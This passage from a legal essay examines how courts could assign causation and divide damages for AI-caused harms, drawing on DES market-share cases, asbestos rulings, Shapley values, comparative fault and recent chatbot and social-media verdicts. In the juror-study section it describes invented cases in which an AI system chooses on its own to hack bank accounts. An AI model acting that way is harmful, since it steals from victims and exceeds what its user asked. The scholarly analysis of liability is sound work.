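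The court refused to apply the hunters' rule directly, because only five of the companies were before it and the culprit might not have been among them. It also refused to hold the whole industry responsible for its shared safety standards. A federal court had suggested that approach in a case about exploding blasting caps, but blasting caps had only six main American makers.

In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories, the court used each company's share of sales of the drug DES as the chance that it had supplied the pills. Sindell said that six or seven companies had made 90% of the DES on the market. If she sued all of them, there would be only a 10% chance of missing the company that had supplied the pills.

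Under market-share liability, each defendant pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it couldn't have made the product that injured the claimant. One company left the case after showing that it hadn't made DES until after Sindell was born. The claimant must sue the makers of a "substantial" share of the market. The Supreme Court of California didn't define "substantial", but it held in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985) that 10% was too little. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), it confirmed that a company pays only its own share, even if the claimant can't collect the rest.

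*A New Causal Pathway for Recovery in Climate Change Litigation?* (Burman, 2022) reports that American courts have rarely extended this rule beyond DES and that some reject it entirely. Dutch and French courts went further in favour of the daughters. According to the campaign group Plan B, the Dutch Supreme Court held in 1992 that a daughter could recover her whole loss from one company if she showed that DES had injured her, that the company and at least one other had wrongfully sold it at the time, and that nobody could now trace the pills. In 2009, France's highest civil court made two DES makers jointly liable, although one had 80–90% of the market and the other only 10–20%.

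Market-share liability depends on the products being interchangeable. Every DES maker used the same published formula, so one company's pills were as dangerous as another's. AI models differ much more. Suppose the three models that could have written the teacher's letter have these shares of use, and fulfil these percentages of fraudulent requests:

| Model | Share of use | Fraudulent requests fulfilled | Chance it wrote the letter | Payment by share of use | Payment by chance |
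|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 2% | 20% | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Y | 30% | 8% | 40% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Z | 10% | 24% | 40% | $10,000 | $40,000 |

Multiplying the first two figures in each row gives 120 for X and 240 each for Y and Z, and dividing each result by the total of 600 gives the chances. If the court divided the loss by use alone, X's developer would pay three times as much as it should because its model is popular, even though the model refuses nearly all fraudulent requests. The calculation assumes that fraudsters choose models in the same proportions as everyone else. They probably favour Z, so its real chance may be higher.

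Counting tokens would be worse, because a programmer's AI agent can produce millions a day, while the letter needs only a few hundred. In Sindell's case, the court counted only the DES that companies sold to prevent miscarriages. The equivalent here would be the number of fraudulent letters each model writes. A developer that runs its own model could estimate this from its logs, but the maker of an open-weight model couldn't.

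A developer could also use its logs to clear itself, as the late start cleared the DES maker. X's developer could search its records for the letter and show that its model hadn't written it, though this would be harder if the fraudster had reworded the letter. Market-share liability would therefore give developers a reason to keep good logs, which would partly offset the incentive to release weights openly that Ramakrishnan described.

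The patient could use the rule only in a narrower case, such as one where 20 hosting companies offered the same altered copy of A's model. Their products would be nearly interchangeable, and billing records could show how much each copy was used. Thousands of different alterations would not be interchangeable, since one copy may translate recipes while another gives medical advice. Most of their makers also have no sales to count, and downloads are a poor substitute because a person who downloads a model once may never run it, or may use it to serve a million people.

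The patient may not need an exception to sue A. Every copy is derived from A's model, so whichever copy the website used, A's release of the weights was a but-for cause of the injury, unless the website would otherwise have used another model that gave the same advice. The patient would still have to prove that A was careless and that the harm was foreseeable.

### Adding to the risk

British judges have approached the same problem by asking whether the defendant increased the risk of injury. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1973), a House of Lords case, a worker at a brick kiln had developed dermatitis, a skin disease. His employer wasn't at fault for the dust at work but had failed to provide showers, so the man cycled home covered in dust and sweat. Doctors agreed that a shower would have reduced the risk but couldn't say whether it would have prevented the disease.

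The judges allowed his claim. One of them, Lord Reid, saw no substantial difference between materially increasing the risk of an injury and materially contributing to the injury.

That reasoning could cover many careless acts, and the House of Lords limited it in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). Hospital staff had negligently given a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby became blind. The baby also had four conditions that could each have caused the blindness. The judges held that failing to guard against one of five possible causes is not evidence that this cause, rather than one of the other four, did the damage.

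*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), a House of Lords decision, concerned three men who developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after breathing in asbestos dust in several jobs. The risk rises with the amount of dust, but a single fibre might be enough to start the disease, and further exposure doesn't make it worse. Medical experts couldn't show which company's dust was responsible, so the men or their widows would have lost against every company under the but-for test.

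The judges allowed the claims because each company had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham set six conditions, which in short required that each company had broken a duty to protect the worker from asbestos, that the worker had mesothelioma that could realistically have come only from dust at work, and that the limits of science were what prevented him from proving whose dust had caused it.

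Other judges stated the limits differently, and later cases changed them. In the House of Lords' *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), one of the men had also exposed himself to asbestos while self-employed. The judges still allowed the claim, but held that each company should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. They also limited the rule to cases where the possible causes all worked in the same way, so it would not cover, for example, a lung cancer that might have come from either asbestos or smoking.

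Parliament reversed part of that decision within months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a company that negligently exposed someone to asbestos is liable for the whole loss if that person develops mesothelioma, even if others exposed them too. The change applies only to mesothelioma.

In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld a factory owner's liability for the whole loss from a worker's mesothelioma, even though the factory's dust was unlikely to have caused it. Asbestos in the ordinary air gave the worker, Enid Costello, a risk of 24 cases per million, and the factory's dust raised it to 28.39, an increase of 18%. On those figures, there was only about a 15% chance that she would have avoided the disease without the factory's dust.

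The teacher and the patient would struggle to use these cases. Lord Rodger, another of the judges who decided the 2002 asbestos claims, said that the defendant must have put the claimant at risk, not just people in general. Each asbestos company had exposed the man who fell ill, but most of the AI systems that could have caused the harm never reached the teacher or the patient. Burman also cites a reading of English law that limits the exception to gaps in scientific knowledge, whereas the teacher and the patient are missing records.

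A closer match would be the case of a person who spends months talking to two chatbots and then has a breakdown. Suppose careless design led both chatbots to reinforce the same delusions, and psychiatrists can't say which one caused the breakdown. Both companies exposed this person to the same danger, and even complete transcripts might not show which chatbot was the cause. But if an existing illness, drugs or a bereavement could equally explain the breakdown, the companies would rely on the case of the premature baby.

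### When causes act together

The town's case needs a rule for causes that combine. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker developed a lung disease from the combined silica dust of two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust it was at fault for had made a material contribution to the disease, meaning anything more than a negligible one.

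The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a more exact test, known as NESS. A condition is a cause if it was a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**et of actual conditions that was **s**ufficient for the result. In a 1920 Minnesota case, for example, a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire before reaching the claimant's property. If either fire alone would have burned the property down, it would have burned down without the railway's fire, so the but-for test fails. Under NESS, a court can leave the other fire out of the set. The railway's fire, the wind and the dry ground were together enough to burn the property, and the wind and dry ground alone would not have been.

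By the same reasoning, if A's training text and B's medical texts both contained the wrong dose, both count as causes of the dangerous answer.

Suppose it takes 5,000 posts to start a panic about the town's water. The accounts publish 10,000, of which X wrote 4,000, Y wrote 3,000, Z wrote 2,000 and people wrote 1,000. If X had written none, 6,000 posts would remain and the panic would still have started. Removing any other group also leaves more than 5,000, so no group is a but-for cause on its own.

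Under NESS, by contrast, every group of posts is a cause. X's 4,000 posts and the 1,000 human posts add up to exactly the 5,000 needed, so that set is sufficient only if it includes X's posts. Each of the other groups is also necessary to a sufficient set. If the developers had all been careless, a court could then apply several liability and charge X's developer $400,000, Y's $300,000 and Z's $200,000. The town would have to collect the remaining $100,000 from the people who wrote their own posts, or bear that loss itself.

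Burman proposes this combination of NESS and proportional liability for greenhouse gas emissions. It resembles the claim by Lliuya, who asked RWE to pay only its share. Burman argues that the hunters' rule, market-share liability and the increased-risk cases fit climate change badly, because judges created them for situations where nobody knew who had done the harm. Attribution research reduces that uncertainty. It also shows that each emitter's contribution is small, which makes a but-for claim harder to prove, but it gives a court the figures needed to divide the loss.

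American courts applied similar reasoning to pollution long before NESS was named. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), 26 companies had each added a little pollution to a stream, and a New York court held each liable for its proportionate part of the damage. In 2006, a federal court in New York considered claims against 50 makers of the fuel additive MTBE, whose products had mixed together and contaminated private wells. It held that making any one of them pay for all the damage would be "fundamentally unfair".

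The proposal still faces serious legal objections. The American Law Institute endorsed NESS in its 2010 restatement of tort law, but Burman quotes a critic who says it is "not remotely the law" of Massachusetts or most other places. Burman thinks it is less clear that European courts would accept it. Wilde (2021), in *Causation and climate change litigation*, is fairly hopeful that existing British tests could accommodate evidence linking emissions to extreme weather, but warns that policy concerns may deter judges.

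Without a further limit, NESS also counts too many things as causes. Someone who posted the rumour once would be a cause, because that post could complete a set of 5,000. One person's driving would likewise be a cause of a flood. The Institute's restatement therefore generally excuses anyone whose contribution to such a set was trivial. An oil company with 0.4% of emissions would argue that its contribution was trivial.

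### Why the rumour is closer to climate change than the letter

If one of the three models wrote the teacher's letter, a log or a watermark might show which one. If it was Y, the teacher should sue only Y's developer, since the others owe nothing. Better ways to identify the model would remove the need for a special rule.

The rumour has no single source. Perfect logs would show only that X wrote 40% of the posts, much as production records show that Chevron accounts for about 3% of emissions. Better records would make the estimates of each company's share more accurate, but they would not support a case against one company alone.

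However, posts are a much worse unit than tonnes of carbon dioxide, because one post from a famous account may frighten more people than thousands that nobody reads. Counting views would be better, and social media companies have those counts. But if the same people saw the rumour from all three models, a court would still have to decide how much each extra view added to the harm.

The legal scholars Martin Spitzer and Bernhard Burtscher make a similar objection to the climate proposal, arguing that a company with 20% of emissions hasn't necessarily caused 20% of the harm. Burman replies that researchers have methods for calculating shares even when the harm doesn't rise in a straight line with emissions. No comparably tested method exists for rumours, so a court dividing the town's $1 million would rely on a much rougher estimate.

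The town would also have to prove separately that each developer was at fault. X may have produced the most posts because more people use it. X's developer should owe nothing if it took reasonable care. If reasonable safeguards would have stopped half of X's posts, a court might count only 2,000 of them against its developer.

### Charging the innocent

Three of the seven judges in Sindell's case dissented. Justice Richardson objected that a company might have to pay even though it very probably played no part in the injury. A company with 10% of DES sales had a 90% chance of not having made the drug that injured any one claimant. Richardson also thought it unfair that people who couldn't prove who had injured them could choose among many wealthy defendants, while an ordinary claimant gets nothing if the one person responsible is bankrupt. He feared that the rule would discourage new medicines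 and wanted the legislature to decide.

The majority answered that each company would pay roughly the right amount overall. Suppose 1,000 daughters each lost $100,000. A company with 10% of the market would have injured about 100 of them, causing about $10 million in losses. Under market-share liability, it would pay $10,000 to each of the 1,000, most of whom it didn't injure, for a total of $10 million.

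This answer works well for DES but poorly for AI models that differ in safety. In the teacher's example, dividing losses by use would make X's developer pay three times the losses its model causes over many cases, while Z's developer would pay only a quarter of the losses its model causes. The answer also doesn't work where one defendant must pay everything. The owner of Enid Costello's factory paid in full on a 15% chance of having caused the harm, and would overpay heavily if this happened in many cases.

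Refusing to make an exception also has drawbacks. None of the three models is more than 40% likely to have written the letter, so under the ordinary rule all three developers would escape liability in every similar case, even if their models had written every letter. The victims would bear all the losses. Fixing Z, which fulfils 24% of fraudulent requests, would not save its developer any damages.

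In the asbestos case, Lord Bingham accepted that it can be unjust to make a company pay for harm it probably didn't cause, but he thought that leaving the victim with nothing was much worse. His reasoning depended on the fact that every company, including those that hadn't caused the cancer, had broken its duty to protect the worker from that danger.

A careful AI developer has a much stronger objection to being held liable, so the teacher should have to prove carelessness against each developer she sues. X's developer might win by pointing to its 2% rate. If it did, and the court divided the loss in proportion to the chance that each model wrote the letter, the teacher would collect $40,000 each from the developers of Y and Z and bear the other $20,000 herself.

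## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

Once the claimant knows which companies built and sold a chatbot, the court has to decide how much each should pay. Suppose the user of the health chatbot has proved that A, B and C were careless. A skipped its medical safety tests, B trained on texts that contained a wrong dose, and C switched off a filter for dangerous answers. Together, these mistakes led to the overdose and the $100,000 loss. An expert might measure how much harm each mistake did, since training compute is a poor guide to each company's share.

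### Why the savings add up to too much

Removing one oil company from a climate simulation gives a usable share of responsibility because the effects of different companies' emissions nearly add up, but in an AI supply chain the effect of one mistake often depends on the others. For example, if A had tested its model properly, the model might not have output any dose above the safe limit, and B's and C's mistakes would have done no harm.

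Suppose the expert replays the conversation many times for each combination of careful and careless companies. The expected loss is the chance of an overdose multiplied by $100,000:

| Careless companies | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| A only | $10,000 |
| B only | $0 |
| C only | $0 |
| A and B | $40,000 |
| A and C | $20,000 |
| B and C | $0 |
| A, B and C | $100,000 |

If B alone had been careful, the expected loss would have been $20,000, so B's carelessness made a difference of $80,000. By the same reasoning, C's made a difference of $60,000 and A's a difference of $100,000. These figures add up to $240,000, although the user lost only $100,000. Each figure is a correct answer to the but-for question about one company, but adding them counts the same harm more than once.

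A court could scale the three figures down to total $100,000, so that A pays about $41,700, B $33,300 and C $25,000. But scaling fails when either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the harm on its own, as when A's training text and B's medical texts contained the same wrong dose. Both companies would then score zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

### Averaging over every order

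The Shapley value avoids both problems. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of people achieve together. To apply it here, the expert imagines the companies becoming careless one after another and charges each for the loss it adds. The expert repeats this for every possible order and takes the average:

share of company i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(i and the companies before it) − v(the companies before it)]

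Here n is the number of companies, v is the expected loss from the table, and the sum covers all n! orders. Three companies have six possible orders. In thousands of dollars, the results are:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 + 40 = 40 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
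| **Average** | **46.7** | **31.7** | **21.7** |

Of the $100,000 total, A would pay about $46,700, B $31,700 and C $21,700. A would pay the most because no loss would have occurred without its carelessness.

The shares always add up to the whole loss. A company whose carelessness never adds to the loss pays nothing, and two companies whose mistakes have the same effect in every combination pay the same. The method also works when A and B both supplied the same wrong dose. Whichever company is counted first adds the full $100,000 and the other adds nothing, so each adds $50,000 on average and pays that amount.

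With two companies, this is the same calculation Quilcaille and colleagues used for heatwaves, which averaged the effect of adding a producer first with the effect of removing it last. With three companies, that shortcut would give A $55,000, B $40,000 and C $30,000, and the total would be $25,000 too high.

The full method needs far more evidence. There are eight combinations to consider with three companies, and 1,024 with ten. For each combination, the expert has to build a version of the chatbot in which some companies behaved carefully, and the parties will disagree about what careful behaviour would have looked like.

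### What the formula leaves out

The result depends on who counts as a separate company. If A bought B and nothing else changed, their combined share would fall from about $78,300 to $70,000, and C's would rise from $21,700 to $30,000 even though its filter would be no more dangerous.

The formula also can't show whether anyone was at fault. The expert in the example compared careless companies with careful ones, so somebody had already decided what counted as careless. If the expert had removed whole companies instead, A would owe a large share even after taking every reasonable precaution, because there would have been no chatbot without its model.

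The formula also leaves out what each company knew. C might have switched off the filter by accident during an update, or left it off after ten customers complained about dangerous doses. C's share would be $21,700 either way because the expected losses are the same, although most people would blame C much more in the second case.

Control and foreseeability raise similar problems. C could perhaps have restored the filter in minutes, while A would have needed weeks to retrain its model. B may have told A that it was building a tool to summarise medical journals, which would have given A less reason to expect questions from patients. A court might reasonably use the Shapley value as evidence of how much each mistake contributed, then adjust the shares for these other factors.

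### Percentages of fault

American courts usually divide a loss by comparative fault. The jury assigns each party, including the claimant, a percentage of the responsibility. Under American Law Institute guidance, juries should consider how risky each party's conduct was, what the party knew or intended, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a judge divide a loss between defendants in whatever way is "just and equitable", considering each one's responsibility for the damage.

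Neither system uses a formula. A jury that learned about the ten complaints could give C 60% of the responsibility, and no calculation would show that 50% or 70% was the right answer. That flexibility lets the jury consider knowledge and control, but it makes the result hard to predict.

Colorado has adopted this approach for some AI claims through a law that takes effect in January 2027, described in Nguyen, Xu and colleagues' mock-juror study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). In discrimination cases about important decisions that an automated system influenced, courts will divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

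A court can also use percentages to deal with a bankrupt defendant. In the earlier example, A was 20% responsible, B 30% and the bankrupt C 50%. Some American courts and statutes divide a missing share like C's among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In a 1983 California case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, this changed two defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Under this approach, A would pay $40,000 and B $60,000.

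### Tesla and a distracted driver

A Miami jury has divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the maker of an automated system and the person using it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). His car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

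In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It put the losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. CarComplaints.com's *Benavides v. Tesla* gives Tesla's total as $242.57 million.

The percentage of responsibility assigned to Tesla had little effect on what it owed, because most of the total was punitive damages, which the percentage did not reduce. If the jury had assigned Tesla 20% of the responsibility and awarded the same punitive damages, the total would have fallen only to about $226 million.

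Tesla argues that the driver was solely to blame. Fortune (2025) reports that the driver admitted he was wrong to be distracted, but that the jury held Tesla responsible because its technology had also failed. In the health-chatbot case, C could similarly blame a user who ignored the maximum dose on the packet. The Tesla verdict suggests that this argument might reduce C's share of the responsibility without removing it.

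In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected the first challenge to the jury's verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia then asked a federal appeals court to cancel the award or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). That limit would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. No appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

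### Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Newsday (2026) reports that the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, with $2.1 million to come from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube.

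The jury divided responsibility for K.G.M.'s condition only between Meta and YouTube, because the *Verdict Form* listed no one else and required their percentages to add up to 100%. The form omitted TikTok and Snap because they had settled before the trial, and it also omitted K.G.M.'s home life, which Meta blamed for her problems. If the jury had been able to give TikTok and Snap 20% each and had kept the same ratio between Meta and YouTube, Meta's share would have dropped from 70% to 42% and YouTube's from 30% to 18%.

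K.G.M. had to show that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, so the jury could find against the companies without deciding that social media was the only cause. Meta had a stronger argument on causation than YouTube's small share might suggest because, according to Meta, none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had watched its short videos for only about a minute a day on average.

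The judge also told the jurors to consider features such as autoplay and endless feeds but ignore the content of the posts and videos, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. Features and content are hard to separate, because an endless feed of dull posts would probably not keep a child online all day. In an earlier ruling, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) said that Meta could still argue that content caused K.G.M.'s injuries. Hilbert argues that Section 230 doesn't matter when a language model generates the answer, so a jury in the health-chatbot case might not have to separate features from content.

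Under California law, a claimant can collect all of the medical bills and lost earnings from either of two negligent companies, but each company pays compensation for pain and distress only in proportion to its share of the fault. The division of fault therefore matters most when the harm is mainly emotional, as it often is in lawsuits over chatbots.

In June, the trial judge refused to order a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta and YouTube have appealed. Even if the verdict survives, it will be an imperfect guide for A, B and C, because Meta and YouTube ran separate products and neither built on the other's work.

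### Liability for a component

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* might have divided responsibility between a chatbot company and an alleged supplier of its model. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the Character.AI app, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent about ten months talking to chatbots on the app.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) decided which of the plaintiff's claims could continue. It had to assume that her allegations were true. She alleged that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had developed the chatbot model LaMDA as engineers at Google, and that Google's safety and fairness policies led it to refuse to release the model in 2021. The two men left to found Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with chips and cloud computing, then rehired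 both men in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license their company's technology.

Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for a finished product in two situations:

- **The component is defective.** A factory supplies cracked brake discs, and the cracks cause a crash.
- **The maker helps to integrate it badly.** The discs are sound, but the factory takes a substantial part in fitting them to a car that is too heavy for them, which makes the car defective and causes the crash.

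The court said Google wouldn't count as a component maker if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google". The court held that this allegation, together with Google's chips and cloud services, could support a claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Garcia also alleged that the model's humanlike behaviour made the app defective and caused her son's death.

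The point about cloud services is the least convincing part of this reasoning. Every chatbot needs computing power, and supplying it doesn't normally involve deciding how the chatbot behaves. The court cited an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with a car maker without substantially participating in their integration. If A's cloud supplier only rented out chips, it would have a good argument that it was even less involved than the seat company.

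Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. That claim requires her to prove that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing and substantially helped with it. The court held that employees' internal warnings about LaMDA could suggest knowledge. It distinguished the case from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) because Google had allegedly adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs, whereas the companies in *Taamneh* had offered terrorists the same services as everyone else.

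Google said it strongly disagreed. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025) quotes its spokesperson, who called the two companies "entirely separate" and denied that Google had designed, built or run any part of the app. If investigators had obtained the weights of LaMDA and the app's model, they could have tested this by checking whether one descended from the other. A negative result would not have ruled out every form of help, since the founders could have trained a new model using designs they had worked on at Google.

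In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that the ruling is too broad. He suggests that any company that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for their products, and might respond by offering only its own products. He also points out that the court couldn't yet consider what Google or Character Technologies had done to fix the problems the employees had raised.

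His concern is reasonable, but the court relied on unusually close links between the two companies. A company that publishes an open-weight model and has no contact with its users would be much harder to accuse of taking part in the integration. It could still face a claim that the model was defective when released. In the running example, that would be the user's best component claim against A, because A's lack of safety testing left a fault in the model before B or C touched it.

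No court will decide these questions in Garcia's case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that Google, Character.AI and its two founders agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia, and also settled four other cases. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) notes that the court documents didn't disclose the terms. The companies may have agreed how to split the payment, but outsiders can't tell what share Google paid. The court never tested whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, or whether anything Google supplied made the chatbot more dangerous.

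### Responsibility by layer

Hilbert proposes dividing responsibility according to who made each deliberate choice. He separates the making and use of an AI system into five layers, which would apply to the health chatbot roughly as follows:

| Layer | Choice | Party |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | What the model should optimise | A |
| 1 | Training data and methods | A and B |
| 2 | Audience, standing instructions and safeguards | C |
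| 3 | The question | The user |
| 4 | Watching for harm and responding to it | C and the user |

A party would bear more responsibility the more specifically it intended the harmful output, or the more clearly it should have foreseen that kind of output. Hilbert compares this to making dice. A manufacturer whose die always lands on the same number has chosen the result, while the maker of an ordinary die has chosen only the odds. Like the maker of an ordinary die, a developer sets the odds of many possible answers without choosing the one a particular user receives. It can still be responsible if it chose odds that made dangerous answers too likely.

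The proposal gives a court useful reasons to shift responsibility from one party to another. Hilbert describes a chatbot that fails to connect a question about a school shooting with later searches for a school's map and local gun shops. If the deployer had removed the chatbot's memory between messages and added no safeguards, it would bear more of the responsibility. Likewise, a party that removes a model's safeguards should take on some of the developer's share.

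But the layers don't produce percentages, so two juries could agree about every choice in the table and still disagree about whether A should pay 20% or 50%. Hilbert accepts that the shares are difficult to prove when several companies contribute, and calls for clearer precedents or legislation.

Intention alone also doesn't separate careful companies from careless ones, because both make deliberate choices about training data and safeguards. The court would still have to ask whether those choices were reasonable. Hilbert suggests that clear warnings could shift responsibility from the developer of an open-weight model to deployers and users. That seems fair to a deployer that reads the warnings, but much less fair to a patient who never sees them.

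### Contracts between the companies

The companies can also agree on how to divide the cost before anyone is hurt. Their contract may include an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses if someone sues. Nguyen and colleagues argue that model developers and deployers are usually corporations that can negotiate these terms themselves, and cite Microsoft's use of an OpenAI model in its Bing chatbot as an example of such a relationship.

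Suppose C had agreed by contract to indemnify A for any claim about health advice, and the court divided the loss using the Shapley value. The user could still collect $46,700 from A, because the user never signed the contract. A would then recover that money from C, whose total cost would rise from $21,700 to about $68,400. If C were bankrupt, the promise would be worth little and A would bear its own share.

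Such a contract can work well if C has the best information about its patients and charges enough to cover the risk, but it works badly if C is a small company that has to accept A's standard terms. A would then have less reason to pay for better medical tests, because C would cover the cost of skipping them. Many American courts require clear wording in the contract before they make one company pay for another's carelessness.

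The best-known indemnities that AI companies offer their customers cover copyright claims rather than injuries. Companies that use open-weight models often get no indemnity from the developer, since the licences usually disclaim liability. A company couldn't expect a developer to cover its losses just because it had downloaded the developer's weights.

### How people judge the causes

Since juries rarely explain their percentages, researchers have used invented cases to study how people reach them. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with British and American participants. In each story, an AI system hacked into bank accounts or helped someone do so. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it had caused the losses, so the ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

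One experiment with about 160 people varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| What happened | Rating for the AI | Rating for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 62 | 82 |
| The user told it to make money, and the AI chose to hack banks | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 78 | 48 |

People blamed the user more for asking for a crime than for giving a harmless instruction, as a court probably would. But it made little difference to them whether the AI chose only the method or the goal as well. They were also harder on humans than on AIs in the same role. When an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks, the person's rating was 93, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same decision.

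Another experiment added the developer to the story. In one version, the developer had learned from tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions, and about equally so. A court may treat the two cases very differently, because ignoring a known danger can justify punitive damages while carelessness usually can't.

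Adding the developer also lowered the ratings for the user, especially when the user had given only a harmless instruction, but barely changed the ratings for the AI. A deployer's lawyer might therefore benefit from telling the jury about the base developer, although this experiment didn't include a separate deployer.

When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out, the user's rating for the harmless instruction fell from 51 to 25, even though the user's conduct was the same. The tool scored 78 and the language model 69, which suggests that people may put more blame on the part closest to the harm. But both parts belonged to one system, so the experiment doesn't show how people would divide responsibility between two companies.

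### When jurors blame the AI itself

A court can't make an AI system pay damages, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame that people would otherwise give the AI. Each of 199 American participants judged two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files.

Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. Of the 190 whose answers passed a comprehension check on both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. The researchers then explained that the AI couldn't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again. Three participants had given identical answers about the leaked manuscript, but went on to redistribute the AI's 15% differently:

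| | Victim | User | Deployer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| One participant afterwards | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
| Another afterwards | 12% | 41% | 47% | – |
| The other afterwards | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

For a $100,000 loss, the victim would be entitled to $90,000 under the first participant's final answer but $75,000 under the last participant's. Under several liability, the deployer would owe $30,000 instead of $55,000.

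In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. That figure overstates the problem because it includes people who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for this, the victim or user still received extra blame in 27% of cases. A court could reduce the effect by telling jurors to count the AI's conduct as the deployer's, much as the law makes employers responsible for their employees' carelessness at work. Whether it should depends on whether the deployer should be responsible for every mistake the AI makes, including those the deployer took reasonable care to prevent.

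The participants were better at ranking the parties than at choosing exact percentages. The researchers asked them separately whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. When these answers made one party look more responsible than another, participants gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when participants gave identical answers about two parties, the percentages they assigned were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. A jury's finding that C was more to blame than B may therefore be more reliable than a finding that C was 45% responsible rather than 35%.

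That matters most in states where a small change in the percentages has a large effect on the payment. In the final stage, the researchers explained rules of this kind to some participants, including one that made the deployer liable for the whole loss if its share reached 51%. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, citing a promise about data safety that the story didn't mention.

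Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that heard about rules without thresholds. The study found no clear effect for any single rule, although together the rules made outcomes favouring the victim about 4 percentage points more likely. Real jurors also discuss the case with each other, and lawyers may persuade them to change their minds.

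Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for deployers and users who were careless with generative AI. The victim could then collect the user's share from a careless deployer, which usually has more money. This wouldn't help when jurors move the AI's blame to the victim. In 23 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, they did this without increasing the user's blame. The deployer was the only company in the study, so the results don't show how jurors would divide the loss among A, B and C.

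## Laws that ease or replace proof of causation

A jury can divide the loss among A, B and C only after the user has proved that the companies' mistakes caused it. Legislators can make that proof easier, take defences away from the companies, or set up a fund that pays injured people regardless of which company was to blame. When injured people have less to prove, companies will more often pay for harm they didn't cause.

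### What the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires.

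If C launched its chatbot in 2025, the 1985 rules still apply, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether they cover software. But under the explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a substantially modified product counts as new from the day of the modification. If C switched to a model with new risks in 2027, the 2024 rules would probably apply from then on.

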